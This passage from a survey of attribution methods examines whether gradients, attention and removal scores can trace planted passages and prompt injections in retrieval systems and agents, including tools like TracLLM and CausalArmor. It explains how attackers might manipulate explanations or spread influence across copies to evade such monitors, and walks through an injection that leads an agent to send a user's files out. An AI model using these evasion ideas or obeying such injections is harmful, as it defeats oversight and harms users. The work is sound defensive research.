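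The explanation that Ghorbani and colleagues give starts from second derivatives. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for its chosen label. A small shift $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the gradient never changes. The simplest model with a fragile gradient passes a weighted sum through a curve, $f = g(w^\top x)$, and the relative change in the gradient at pixel $i$ is

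$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = w^\top \delta \; \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, then $w^\top\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For $d$ weights of equal size and a total length of 1, that comes to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so steps too small to see add up to about 388 times $\epsilon$. (In this toy model every pixel's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking survives. Some scores can rise while others fall only in a network with more layers.)

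Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network rather than the attribution methods. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images, but that sensitivity changes quickly between them. They suggest that turning inputs into discrete steps might be a defence. Text is already discrete, which is one reason to doubt that the image results carry over to it unchanged.

### An output that stays put while its gradient flips

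A function of two inputs shows how a correct gradient can still mislead. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + e\,\sin\!\left(\frac{x_2}{e^2}\right), \qquad e = 0.01,$$

where $e$ is just a small constant. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is always 1. With respect to $x_2$ it is $\frac{1}{e}\cos(x_2/e^2)$, which swings between +100 and −100.

| $x_2$ | What $x_2$ adds to the output | Gradient in $x_2$ | Fall in output if $x_2$ is set to zero |
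|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| 0.000157 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.000314 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 0.000314 leaves the output unchanged and flips the gradient from +100 to −100. A score that takes the gradient's absolute value would be 100 at both ends and zero halfway between them.

At either end, the gradient makes $x_2$ look a hundred times as important as $x_1$. But setting $x_2$ to zero from any value changes the output by at most 0.01, while setting $x_1$ from 1 to zero lowers it by 1. Removal therefore ranks the two inputs correctly, but the gradient doesn't, because it only describes the effect of steps much smaller than 0.0003.

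### Curvature as the cause

Ghorbani and colleagues mostly disturbed the maps without controlling what they turned into. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made a map match a target they had chosen. They altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its map looked like the map of a cat. They tested six attribution methods on 100 images each. The label never changed, and the median change in the class probabilities was on the order of 0.001.

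They explain the cause geometrically. All inputs with the same output $c$ form a surface, $S = \{p : f(p) = c\}$, so changing the input while holding the output constant means moving along $S$. The output doesn't change in any direction along $S$, so the gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient's direction, $n = \nabla f / \lVert\nabla f\rVert$, can therefore turn only as fast as the surface bends. They derive a bound on this turning in four steps.

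1. Their networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The kink at zero has no finite second derivative, so the proof replaces ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, a rounded version that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The slope of softplus stays between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is at most proportional to $\beta$. Multiplying through the layers gives $\lVert H\rVert \le \beta\tilde{C}$, where $\tilde{C}$ depends only on the network's weights.
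2. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 along the surface. As the input moves along $u$, the direction $n$ turns towards $v$ at the rate $v^\top H u / \lVert\nabla f\rVert$. The length of the gradient changes too, but that contributes only a term along $\nabla f$, which has no component along the surface.
3. These rates form a symmetric matrix, and its eigenvalues are, up to sign, the principal curvatures of the surface. No eigenvalue can exceed the norm of the whole matrix. If the gradient is never shorter than some $\kappa > 0$ in the region, the largest curvature satisfies $|\lambda_{\max}| \le \beta\tilde{C}/\kappa$.
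4. Now walk from $p_0$ to $p$ by the shortest path that stays on the surface, and call its length $d_g$. Over each short stretch, $n$ changes by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the stretch.

Adding up the stretches gives

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0), \qquad C = \tilde{C}/\kappa.$$

The distance in the bound, $d_g$, is measured along the surface, and on a strongly curved surface it can be far longer than the straight line between the two inputs. For the sine function, the surfaces of constant output are wavy lines in the plane, with a peak curvature of $1/e^3$, or one million for $e = 0.01$. The points at $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.000314$ are very close, but the path between them along the wave goes out by 0.01 and back, so $d_g$ is about 0.02, some 64 times the straight-line distance.

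For this pair, the first part of the bound allows a change of 20,000, while the actual change is 2, the most by which two vectors of length 1 can differ. So the bound limits the change only when curvature times distance is below 2. High curvature allows for manipulation but doesn't prove that anyone can carry it out. The experiments with images provide evidence that someone can.

### Smoothing the explanation

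Since the bound is proportional to $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus units and a small $\beta$, around 1. The original network still makes the prediction. This method, called $\beta$-smoothing, recovered the original maps from manipulated images, as did SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a network with one layer, $\beta$-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of copies. $\beta$-smoothing needs one pass forward and back, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

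They also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as an attacker who knew of the defence would. These maps were much harder to steer towards a target, though the tests don't show that they were immune.

In the sine example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to $x_2$ covers many waves, so the true average of its gradient is practically zero and $x_1$ correctly ranks first. But with only 50 noisy copies, the estimated average would typically be off by about 10, and $x_2$ would still usually rank first. The function is extreme, but it shows that a practical amount of averaging may not be enough. A smoothed score also describes an altered version of the network, so an overseer who uses one has the same worry as with a stand-in model.

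Training networks to produce stable explanations was left to later work. By 2026, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treated this kind of manipulation as well documented. They add that attribution methods often disagree even without an attacker. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also point out that gradient scores measure association, and that interpreting them causally requires assumptions that researchers rarely state.

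### Whether attention explains a prediction

The sceptics' case against attention has its own history. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out two conditions that attention weights should meet if they faithfully explain a prediction:

1. The weights should correlate with other measures of how much a word matters, such as gradients and leave-one-out scores.
2. Different weights should produce a different prediction. If they don't, both sets of weights are equally plausible as explanations.

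They concluded that neither condition holds consistently. Most of their tests used BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included rating film reviews, classifying hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

They tested the first condition with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention's average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class, and its correlation with leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. For film reviews, the correlation with gradients was 0.37, which means that the two rankings put a random pair of words in the same order about 68% of the time. Agreement was weaker on questions about news articles, the task closest to answering from retrieved text, at 0.20 for gradients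 and 0.16 for leave-one-out.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words may add noise to $\tau$, and that agreement could be strong for the few most important words. That would matter for tracing, which depends only on the top of the ranking. But noise alone doesn't explain why gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention.

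The correlation between attention and gradients seems to depend heavily on the encoder. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. In a recurrent network, the vector at one position also carries information about the surrounding words, so the attention weight on a position doesn't exactly measure attention to the word there. Language models also mix information between positions. A token in a later passage can carry information from an earlier one, so attention to the later passage may partly reflect the earlier one.

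For the second condition, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". A very different set of weights, which emphasized "was", gave the same prediction of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly constant. On many inputs, the difference was close to the largest possible.

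The one clear exception was patients with diabetes. A few words in their records are enough to show the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction. The bridge question looks more like this case than like a film review, because only one of the ten passages contains "1961". Changing the attention without changing the answer may therefore be harder there than Jain and Wallace's general result suggests.

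### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the second condition. Their first objection is that attention weights are computed by a part of the model that was trained together with the rest. If a researcher instead sets the weights by hand, separately for each input, they may not be weights that any trained model would produce.

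They also object that the existence of another explanation doesn't refute the first one. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so many different weightings of the words will give the same number. On this view, attention provides an explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

They then ran their own tests. Replacing the learned weights with uniform ones barely hurt performance on two news datasets (F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). They set those datasets aside because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so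 much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable.

Next they trained complete models to match the original predictions while placing their attention weights on different words. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had produced by hand. To test whether the new weights were as good as the old ones, they fed both to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table gives that network's F1.

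| Dataset | Uniform weights | Original attention | Misleading attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful on three of the four datasets, so they seem to contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that misleading attention weights exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

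*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for inputs should use saliency methods rather than attention, since researchers designed those methods for the purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, called the debate over attention "unlikely to be resolved soon". In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker who controls a model can train it to show misleading attention with little loss of accuracy.

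Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is the one that matters for planted passages. An attacker who adds text to a collection can't set attention weights directly, so misleading weights help the attacker only if some text makes the unmodified model compute them. The advice to prefer saliency methods hasn't helped with tracing so far either. In tests by Wang and colleagues, even plain averaged attention did far better than gradients.

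### From pixels to passages

Ghorbani and Dombrowski could change every pixel of the input by any tiny amount, but an attacker who plants one passage among ten controls about a tenth of the context and can only choose words. No word lies a thousandth of the way from "opened" to "closed", so the attacker can't directly exploit a function like the sine example, whose gradient flips within a tiny distance. Still, every change of word is a large step in the space of token vectors, and a large step can also land somewhere with a very different gradient.

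Another difference is that the image studies keep the prediction fixed, while the attacker wants to change it from "1934" to "1961". This matters less than it seems. Once a planted passage produces "1961" and gets a high score, the attacker has to lower the score without losing that answer. This is the same problem the sceptics studied, with the wrong answer as the prediction to hold constant. Their results therefore bear on half of the attacker's task. They don't show whether the wording that hides a passage also keeps it persuasive, or whether the retriever would still pick it.

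The size of the unit being scored also matters. Saliency maps score pixels, and the attention debate is about words. An overseer who filters or traces passages needs one number per passage, and scores can shift a lot between words in a passage without changing its total.

### Swapping words while the label stays the same

The closest evidence on text comes from classifiers. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, replaced a few words in a text with near-synonyms and measured how far the attribution scores changed. They define the robustness of an attribution method $A$ on a text $s$ as

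$$r = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}}\, d\big[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big],$$

where $\tilde{s}$ ranges over edited versions that keep the predicted class, and $d$ is the distance between the two sets of word scores. They compute $d$ from the Pearson correlation $\rho$ as $1 - (\rho + 1)/2$. Identical scores give $d = 0$, and unrelated ones give 0.5.

The experiments covered six types of network, three of them transformers, and five datasets, including news, film reviews and restaurant reviews. The explanation methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and, for the networks that have it, attention. The correlation fell substantially for every network and every method, though it seemed to fall less for attention in the transformers than for the other combinations.

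In one film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" lowered the correlation of the integrated-gradients scores to 0.18. In a news item, three changes lowered it to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the topic "World" only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. One of the three replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", so the edits didn't always preserve the meaning, even if the topic stayed the same.

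The follow-up, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), addresses that weakness by taking the size of the edit into account. It uses Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much an output can change for a given change in the input. Dombrowski and colleagues' bound has the same form. For text, the size of an edit depends on how far the meaning shifts, how much less likely the wording becomes under a language model, and how many grammatical errors appear. By this stricter measure, a new attack altered explanations more than earlier attacks did, and with less noticeable edits.

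These studies show that whole-word edits can disturb attribution scores too, which removes one doubt about the image results. Ivankay and colleagues' edits also worked on networks and explanation methods other than those used to find them, so an attacker might not need to know which tool the overseer runs.

The classifiers choose among at most five labels, however, and the edits can fall anywhere in the text. A low correlation between word scores also doesn't mean that a whole passage has become less conspicuous. Suppose the planted bridge passage has 28% of the attention, split among three tokens with 12%, 10% and 6%. If a rewording changes these shares to 6%, 12% and 10%, the correlation between the old and new scores is −0.5, but the passage still has 28% and the variance filter would still drop it. To hide a passage, an attacker has to shift attention from it to the genuine ones, and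 none of these studies measured that shift.

### Newer gradient methods for language models

The text classifiers in these studies are much smaller than the models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Newer methods target the larger models directly. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, start from a known weakness of gradients: the slope at a point can be almost zero even though the function is not flat. For example, softplus with $\beta = 1$ has a slope of about 0.00005 at an input of −10, but raising the input to 2 lifts the output from almost zero to 2.1. A gradient taken at −10 would therefore assign almost no importance to an input that can matter a great deal.

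HETA scores each context token $i$ by its contribution to the next token the model writes:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, I_i),$$

with both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, set to 0.5 by default (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with softplus). $M_i$ follows attention through the layers to the position where the model writes and takes the size of the value vectors into account, which plain attention scores leave out. $S_i$ estimates the second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the token's vector. $I_i$ measures how far the model's predictions for the next token shift when token $i$ is masked.

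Only $S_i$ is related to gradient attribution. $M_i$ is an attention score and $I_i$ is a removal score, so a good result for HETA wouldn't show that gradients have become reliable. In HETA's ablation tests, removing any of the three parts made the results worse.

In one test, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs, each joining a piece of a story to a science passage that answers a question. They then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the science passage. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four language models, while integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28, and attention followed through the layers did slightly worse. Pramanik and colleagues define the measure so that all attributions in a paragraph add up to one, so no score should exceed 1. The published figures must be on some other scale, and only their order is safe to use. That order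 suggests that integrated gradients pick up irrelevant text even without an attack.

HETA was also more stable than the other methods when Pramanik and colleagues added random noise to the token vectors, turned active sentences into passive ones or varied the text-generation settings. None of these tests includes an attacker who searches for the worst case, and in the image studies a deliberate search disrupted explanations far more than random noise did.

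HETA's curvature term also calls for caution. It treats high curvature as a sign of importance, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues argue that high curvature makes gradients easy to manipulate and propose smoothing it away. In the sine example, the second derivative reaches one million for $x_2$ and is always zero for $x_1$, so a score based on curvature alone would favour $x_2$, even though it hardly matters. Only something like the masking term would correct this.

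Retrieval also makes length a problem. The main HETA experiments used sequences of 512 tokens, with some runs at 2,048, while the injection tests for AttnTrace used documents of more than 10,000 words. Pramanik and colleagues list longer running times, higher memory use and lower efficiency on long texts among HETA's limitations. They didn't test HETA on planted passages, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more of them than the plain gradient scores did in Wang and colleagues' tests, where those scores found at most a third.

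## The case for removing passages and watching the answer

Attention and gradient scores come from a single run of the model. The third position is that a single run can't show what changed an answer, so an overseer should remove a passage, run the model again and measure the difference. If a planted passage made the model write "1961", removing it should make "1961" less likely. Rewording the passage might lower its attention score or distort its gradient score without weakening its effect on the answer. It is harder for an attacker to lower the removal score without weakening that effect, because the effect is what the score measures.

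The test also works on closed models because it needs only their outputs. When a closed model doesn't reveal probabilities, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of the old and new answers instead.

### Three removal scores

The leave-one-out score of a passage $s$ is $v(C) - v(C \setminus \{s\})$, where $C$ is the full set of $n$ passages and $v(R)$ is the log-probability of the answer when the model sees only the passages in the set $R$.

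The single-passage score is $v(\{s\})$. It takes only one short run per passage, but it measures the effect a passage could have alone, which may differ from its effect alongside the others. A genuine passage that mentions 1961 as the year of a repainting might score well because, without the other passages, the model's input contains no better date.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, lie between the two. Add the passages to an empty context one at a time in random order, and credit each with the rise in $v$ when it enters. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

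$$\phi(s) = \sum_{R \subseteq C \setminus \{s\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{s\}) - v(R)\big].$$

The values of all passages add up to $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$, the total effect of the context. Computing them exactly requires a run for every subset, which is 1,024 runs for ten passages and too many to run for 200. In practice, software averages over a few random orders.

### Two copies of the same lie

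The standard objection to leave-one-out concerns redundancy. Suppose an attacker planted two of the ten passages, and both say that the bridge opened in 1961. With the other eight passages always in place, the model gives "1961" a probability of 0.95 with both planted passages, 0.94 with either one alone, and 0.05 with neither.

Removing one copy lowers the log-probability by $\ln(0.95/0.94) \approx 0.01$, so each copy gets a leave-one-out score of 0.01. An overseer who relied on that score would clear both copies, yet removing both lowers the log-probability by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$.

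Shapley values handle this case by averaging over the order in which the copies are added. The first copy added raises the log-probability by $\ln(0.94/0.05) \approx 2.93$, and the second raises it by only 0.01. Each copy therefore gets a value of 1.47, and the two values sum to the full increase of 2.94.

In the reverse case, each planted passage contains half of what the model needs. For example, one passage might say that the bridge opened in the same year as the town's library, and the other that the library opened in 1961. The probability of the answer is 0.95 with both passages and 0.05 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the probability to 0.05, so leave-one-out identifies both, while the single-passage score identifies neither. The table shows both cases, and its single-passage row assumes that the other eight passages make no difference.

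| | Two copies | Two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1961" with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| With one | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| With neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.01 | 2.94 |
| Single-passage probability for each | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value of each | 1.47 | 1.47 |

So the objection is sound against leave-one-out, but not against removal in general. An overseer has to remove passages in combination to address it.

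Shapley values have a milder version of the same weakness. With five identical copies, each would get about $2.94/5 \approx 0.59$, so each copy's score falls as the attacker adds more, much as attention does under dispersion. But the group's total stays the same, and irrelevant passages stay near zero.

Wang and colleagues tested the case of two halves by attacking GPT-4o-mini with pairs of texts that worked only together. The single-passage score found 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the planted false content. TracLLM, which includes Shapley values, found 95% of the instructions and 91% of the false content.

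### ContextCite: random removals and a sparse model

The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues removes many passages at once. ContextCite usually works on sentences, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and deletes the rest.
2. It runs the model on what is left and records the probability $p$ of the original answer. It then converts $p$ to the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
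3. After repeating this, it fits a linear model that predicts the logit from the sentences present:

$$\hat{g} = b + \sum_{i} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score.

The fitting method, LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the $|w_i|$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This makes sense if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more, and they usually found only a handful. The penalty also reduces the number of runs the method needs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to fit a model for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs besides the original.

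ContextCite can identify two copies of a lie because its random deletions remove both copies a quarter of the time. In the bridge example, an ordinary linear fit to the four combinations of keeping or deleting each copy gives each one a weight of 2.94 on the logit scale. The fit is poor, since it predicts a probability of 0.80 with one copy when the true value is 0.94, but it ranks both copies far above an irrelevant passage.

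More copies make the effect of each one harder to detect. With five copies, the effect of one is visible only when the other four are removed, which happens in one draw out of 16, or about two of 32. With ten copies, it happens in one draw out of 512. Shapley sampling is much less sensitive to the number of copies, because each of ten copies comes before the other nine in a tenth of all random orders. This may be part of the reason ContextCite trailed TracLLM in tests with five planted texts, even with 500 runs per answer.

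Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the weights predict the effect of further removals. They added up the weights of the sentences in each new random subset and compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the true probabilities. The rankings agreed closely for questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. They also planted prompt injections, some written by hand and some optimised to make the model obey. ContextCite ranked both kinds as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The optimised attacks weren't designed to lower the injection's score.

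### TracLLM: a search through groups

Shapley values become expensive in long contexts. TracLLM reduces the cost by scoring groups of texts and discarding the groups that don't seem to matter. Take a context of 200 texts in which the overseer wants the five most influential:

1. TracLLM halves the context repeatedly until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25.
2. It scores each group as if it were a single passage and keeps the best five.
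3. It splits those five in half and scores the ten new groups.
4. It repeats this until the five survivors are single texts.

The groups shrink from 25 texts to 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so the search takes six rounds and computes at most 58 group scores instead of 200 individual ones. It can miss a planted text whose group scores badly early on, because it never returns to a discarded group.

Wang and colleagues add two refinements. First, for Shapley values, they average only the largest 20% of a group's credits. In the bridge example, each copy would get about 2.93 instead of 1.47, because the orders in which it came second would no longer pull down the average. Each of the two halves would get 2.94. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, this change raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90. Second, they run the search separately with single-passage, leave-one-out and Shapley scores, then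 take each text's highest result. A text that any of the three methods can detect should therefore rank high, but a harmless text can also become a suspect if just one of its scores is inflated.

In the comparison with AttnTrace, TracLLM was hardly better than the much faster single-passage score on injections. Its advantage is larger when the attacker plants only one text, which is likely if the attacker has limited access. In that case, TracLLM found 93% of planted instructions and 92% of false passages, while the single-passage score found 84% and 78%.

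Removing the five texts that TracLLM identified also stopped most attacks. With three injected instructions, the attack success rate fell from 77–96% to at most 3%. With three false passages, it fell from 50% to 7% on Natural Questions, from 68% to 19% on HotpotQA and from 39% to 16% on MS-MARCO. Even without an attack, the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on 5%, 17% and 9% of these questions, respectively, so the attacks had little remaining effect on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

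Speed is the main drawback. Plain Shapley sampling needed 1,876 seconds per answer on MuSiQue to match TracLLM's accuracy. TracLLM took 404 seconds, which is still too slow for a filter.

### RAGOrigin: removal combined with relevance

RAGOrigin, which rivalled AttnTrace on ordinary attacks, takes only about two seconds. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (*Who Taught the Lie?*, 2025) designed it to search the whole document collection, including planted passages that narrowly missed retrieval and could cause the same wrong answer again after a clean-up.

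To choose candidates, the software first ranks the collection by similarity to the question, then gives the model one batch of passages at a time. For the bridge question, the first batch of ten produces the wrong answer, "1961". If the second batch produces "1934", half of the batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer, and the search stops with 20 candidates. If it also produces "1961", the search continues.

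RAGOrigin then gives each candidate three scores. The first is the retriever's measure of similarity between the passage and the question. The second is how well a stand-in model can predict the question given the passage. The third is a single-passage score, the average log-probability that the stand-in assigns to each token of the wrong answer given only that passage. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the candidates into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average as planted.

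Zhang and colleagues report that, with five planted passages per question, the tool wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine candidates and missed at most about 1% of planted passages across nine attacks and five datasets. It cost at most $0.0004 per wrong answer. None of the three scores gave consistent results alone.

Only the third score involves changing the context and watching the answer. The other two measure relevance, which helps because an attacker must write a relevant passage to get it retrieved. RAGOrigin is therefore good at detecting planted passages, but its results are weaker evidence of what changed the answer. Its clustering step always produces a group of suspect passages, even if the model misread a genuine passage. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has already established that an attack caused the error.

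### Contexts the model never saw

Another objection is that removal creates artificial inputs. A model might respond oddly to a context with half its sentences missing, and the score would then reflect that odd response as well as the text's influence. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone who controls a model can exploit this by making it behave differently on altered inputs, but an attacker who only plants passages doesn't control the model.

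The objection is weaker for retrieved passages than for pixels. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square creates an image no camera would produce, but removing one passage from a list of ten leaves an ordinary list of nine. Deleting a whole passage also leaves the others intact, whereas deleting sentences at random can leave a pronoun without the noun it refers to, or a conclusion without its premise.

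The overseer also has to decide how to remove a passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text, which they describe as a design choice because they could have used a placeholder instead. Deletion moves later passages forward, and position can affect how a model uses them. A placeholder keeps the positions but shows the model that something is missing. Each method measures a slightly different effect, so a removal score is always relative to the method used.

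### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also have little effect because the model would have given the same answer without it. Suppose the model had learned in training that the bridge opened in 1961. If the probability of "1961" is 0.95 with the planted passage and 0.90 without it, the leave-one-out score is only 0.05. The passage supports the answer as clearly as before, but the model can still produce the answer from its training when the passage is removed.

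In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller trained copies of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context of six segments, three from those documents and three from documents outside the training set. This let them compare the attribution scores for the same context before and after a model had learned part of it.

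Scores from ContextCite, TracLLM and AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out) shifted downwards after training, and the rankings changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the four methods tested, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.33, so the lowest results are close to chance.

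Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which segments came from the training documents. The best result was 52% correct, against 50% for guessing. None of the methods was designed for this task, so the test depended on rules the researchers devised for turning scores into labels.

They call such attributions unfaithful because a segment that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model could supply the same fact without it. That is reasonable if the score is meant to show which passages support an answer, but less convincing if it is meant to show what changed the answer. In the second case, a low score for the planted passage is correct if the model would have written "1961" anyway, but it doesn't prove that the passage is irrelevant or harmless.

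The effect on tracing attacks is therefore limited as long as the false claim is new to the model. It becomes serious if the claim has circulated long enough to enter the training data, because the model would then still give the wrong answer after every planted passage was removed. The overseer would at least learn that the context was not the only source of the wrong answer.

The same experiments show that redundancy is common even without an attacker. Before the extra training, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, recovered 86% of the accuracy it gained from the full context when given only the segment that TracLLM ranked highest. Removing that segment from the full context lost only 25% of the gain, presumably because other segments contained overlapping information.

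### Influence that passes through the model's own words

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can hide a passage's influence. Suppose the model first writes "One source dates the opening to 1961" and then "The bridge opened in 1961". ContextCite can score a single sentence of the response, but it leaves the model's earlier text unchanged. With the first sentence still there, deleting the planted passage might lower the probability of the second only from 0.99 to 0.97, for a score of 0.02.

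Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence. They score how much each piece of generated text depends on the context and on all the text generated before it. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores for each piece add up to one. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct influences, the total influence along all paths is

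$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because later text can't influence earlier text.

Suppose 0.1 of the influence on the final answer comes directly from the planted passage, 0.1 directly from a genuine one, and 0.8 from the reasoning. Of the influence on the reasoning, 0.9 comes from the planted passage and 0.1 from the genuine one. The two passages tie at 0.1 on direct influence alone. When influence through the reasoning is included, the total is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ for the planted passage and 0.18 for the genuine one.

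Across four open models and tasks that require several steps of reasoning, this approach improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that the graph is an approximation, because influence inside a model doesn't add up linearly. Setting negative scores to zero also erases the influence of passages that made the answer less likely. An overseer with enough computing power could instead delete the passage and have the model generate its whole response again, including its reasoning.

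### CausalArmor: the request against the outside text

Removal scores have a more urgent use in software agents, because an agent that obeys a prompt injection may send money or leak files before anyone complains. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent just before it takes a privileged action, one that can do serious or irreversible harm. It compares the influence of the user's request with that of each piece of untrusted text, such as a web page or tool output.

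The score for any component $X$ of the context is the leave-one-out score per token of the proposed action $Y$:

$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}.$$

CausalArmor flags a piece of text $S$ if $\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$, where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ is a margin the operator can set. The default, $\tau = 0$, flags any text that influences the action more than the request does. At that setting, dividing by $|Y|$ doesn't change which text is flagged, because it scales both sides equally.

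Suppose a user asks an agent to read a web page about the Ellerby Bridge and email the opening year to a colleague. An injection in the page leads the agent to propose sending the user's files to an outside address. The probability of this action is 0.80 with the full context, 0.75 without the user's request and 0.001 without the page. Before division by length, the request scores 0.06 and the page 6.7, so CausalArmor intervenes. For the requested email, the probability might be 0.90 with the full context, 0.60 without the page and 0.002 without the request. The request then scores 6.1 and the page 0.4, so the agent sends the email.

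When CausalArmor flags a text, another language model rewrites it to remove the instructions. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, since it may repeat the attacker's goal. The agent then decides again. Without the blanking step, the average attack success rate across all models and attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, which is further evidence that a text can continue to influence a model through the model's own words.

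Kim and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B as a stand-in model to compute the scores, so that all the removals for an action could run in one batch. They found that stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks, and those above 8 billion stopped most.

In DoomArena, a benchmark where the attacker tailors its injections to the conversation, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate on Gemini-3-Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks (71.0%, down from 73.6%) and took 38% longer. PiGuard, a trained classifier that looks for suspicious text, reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%, but the agent completed only 55.1% of ordinary tasks. These results support judging text by its effect on the agent rather than by how it looks. However, the DoomArena attacker does not adapt its injections to CausalArmor's scores.

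CausalArmor removes one text at a time, so it also has the redundancy problem. If two web pages contained the same instruction, each might score only 0.01, less than the request's 0.06, and neither would trigger the alarm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread the influence over several texts.

### AttriGuard: a second run with weakened text

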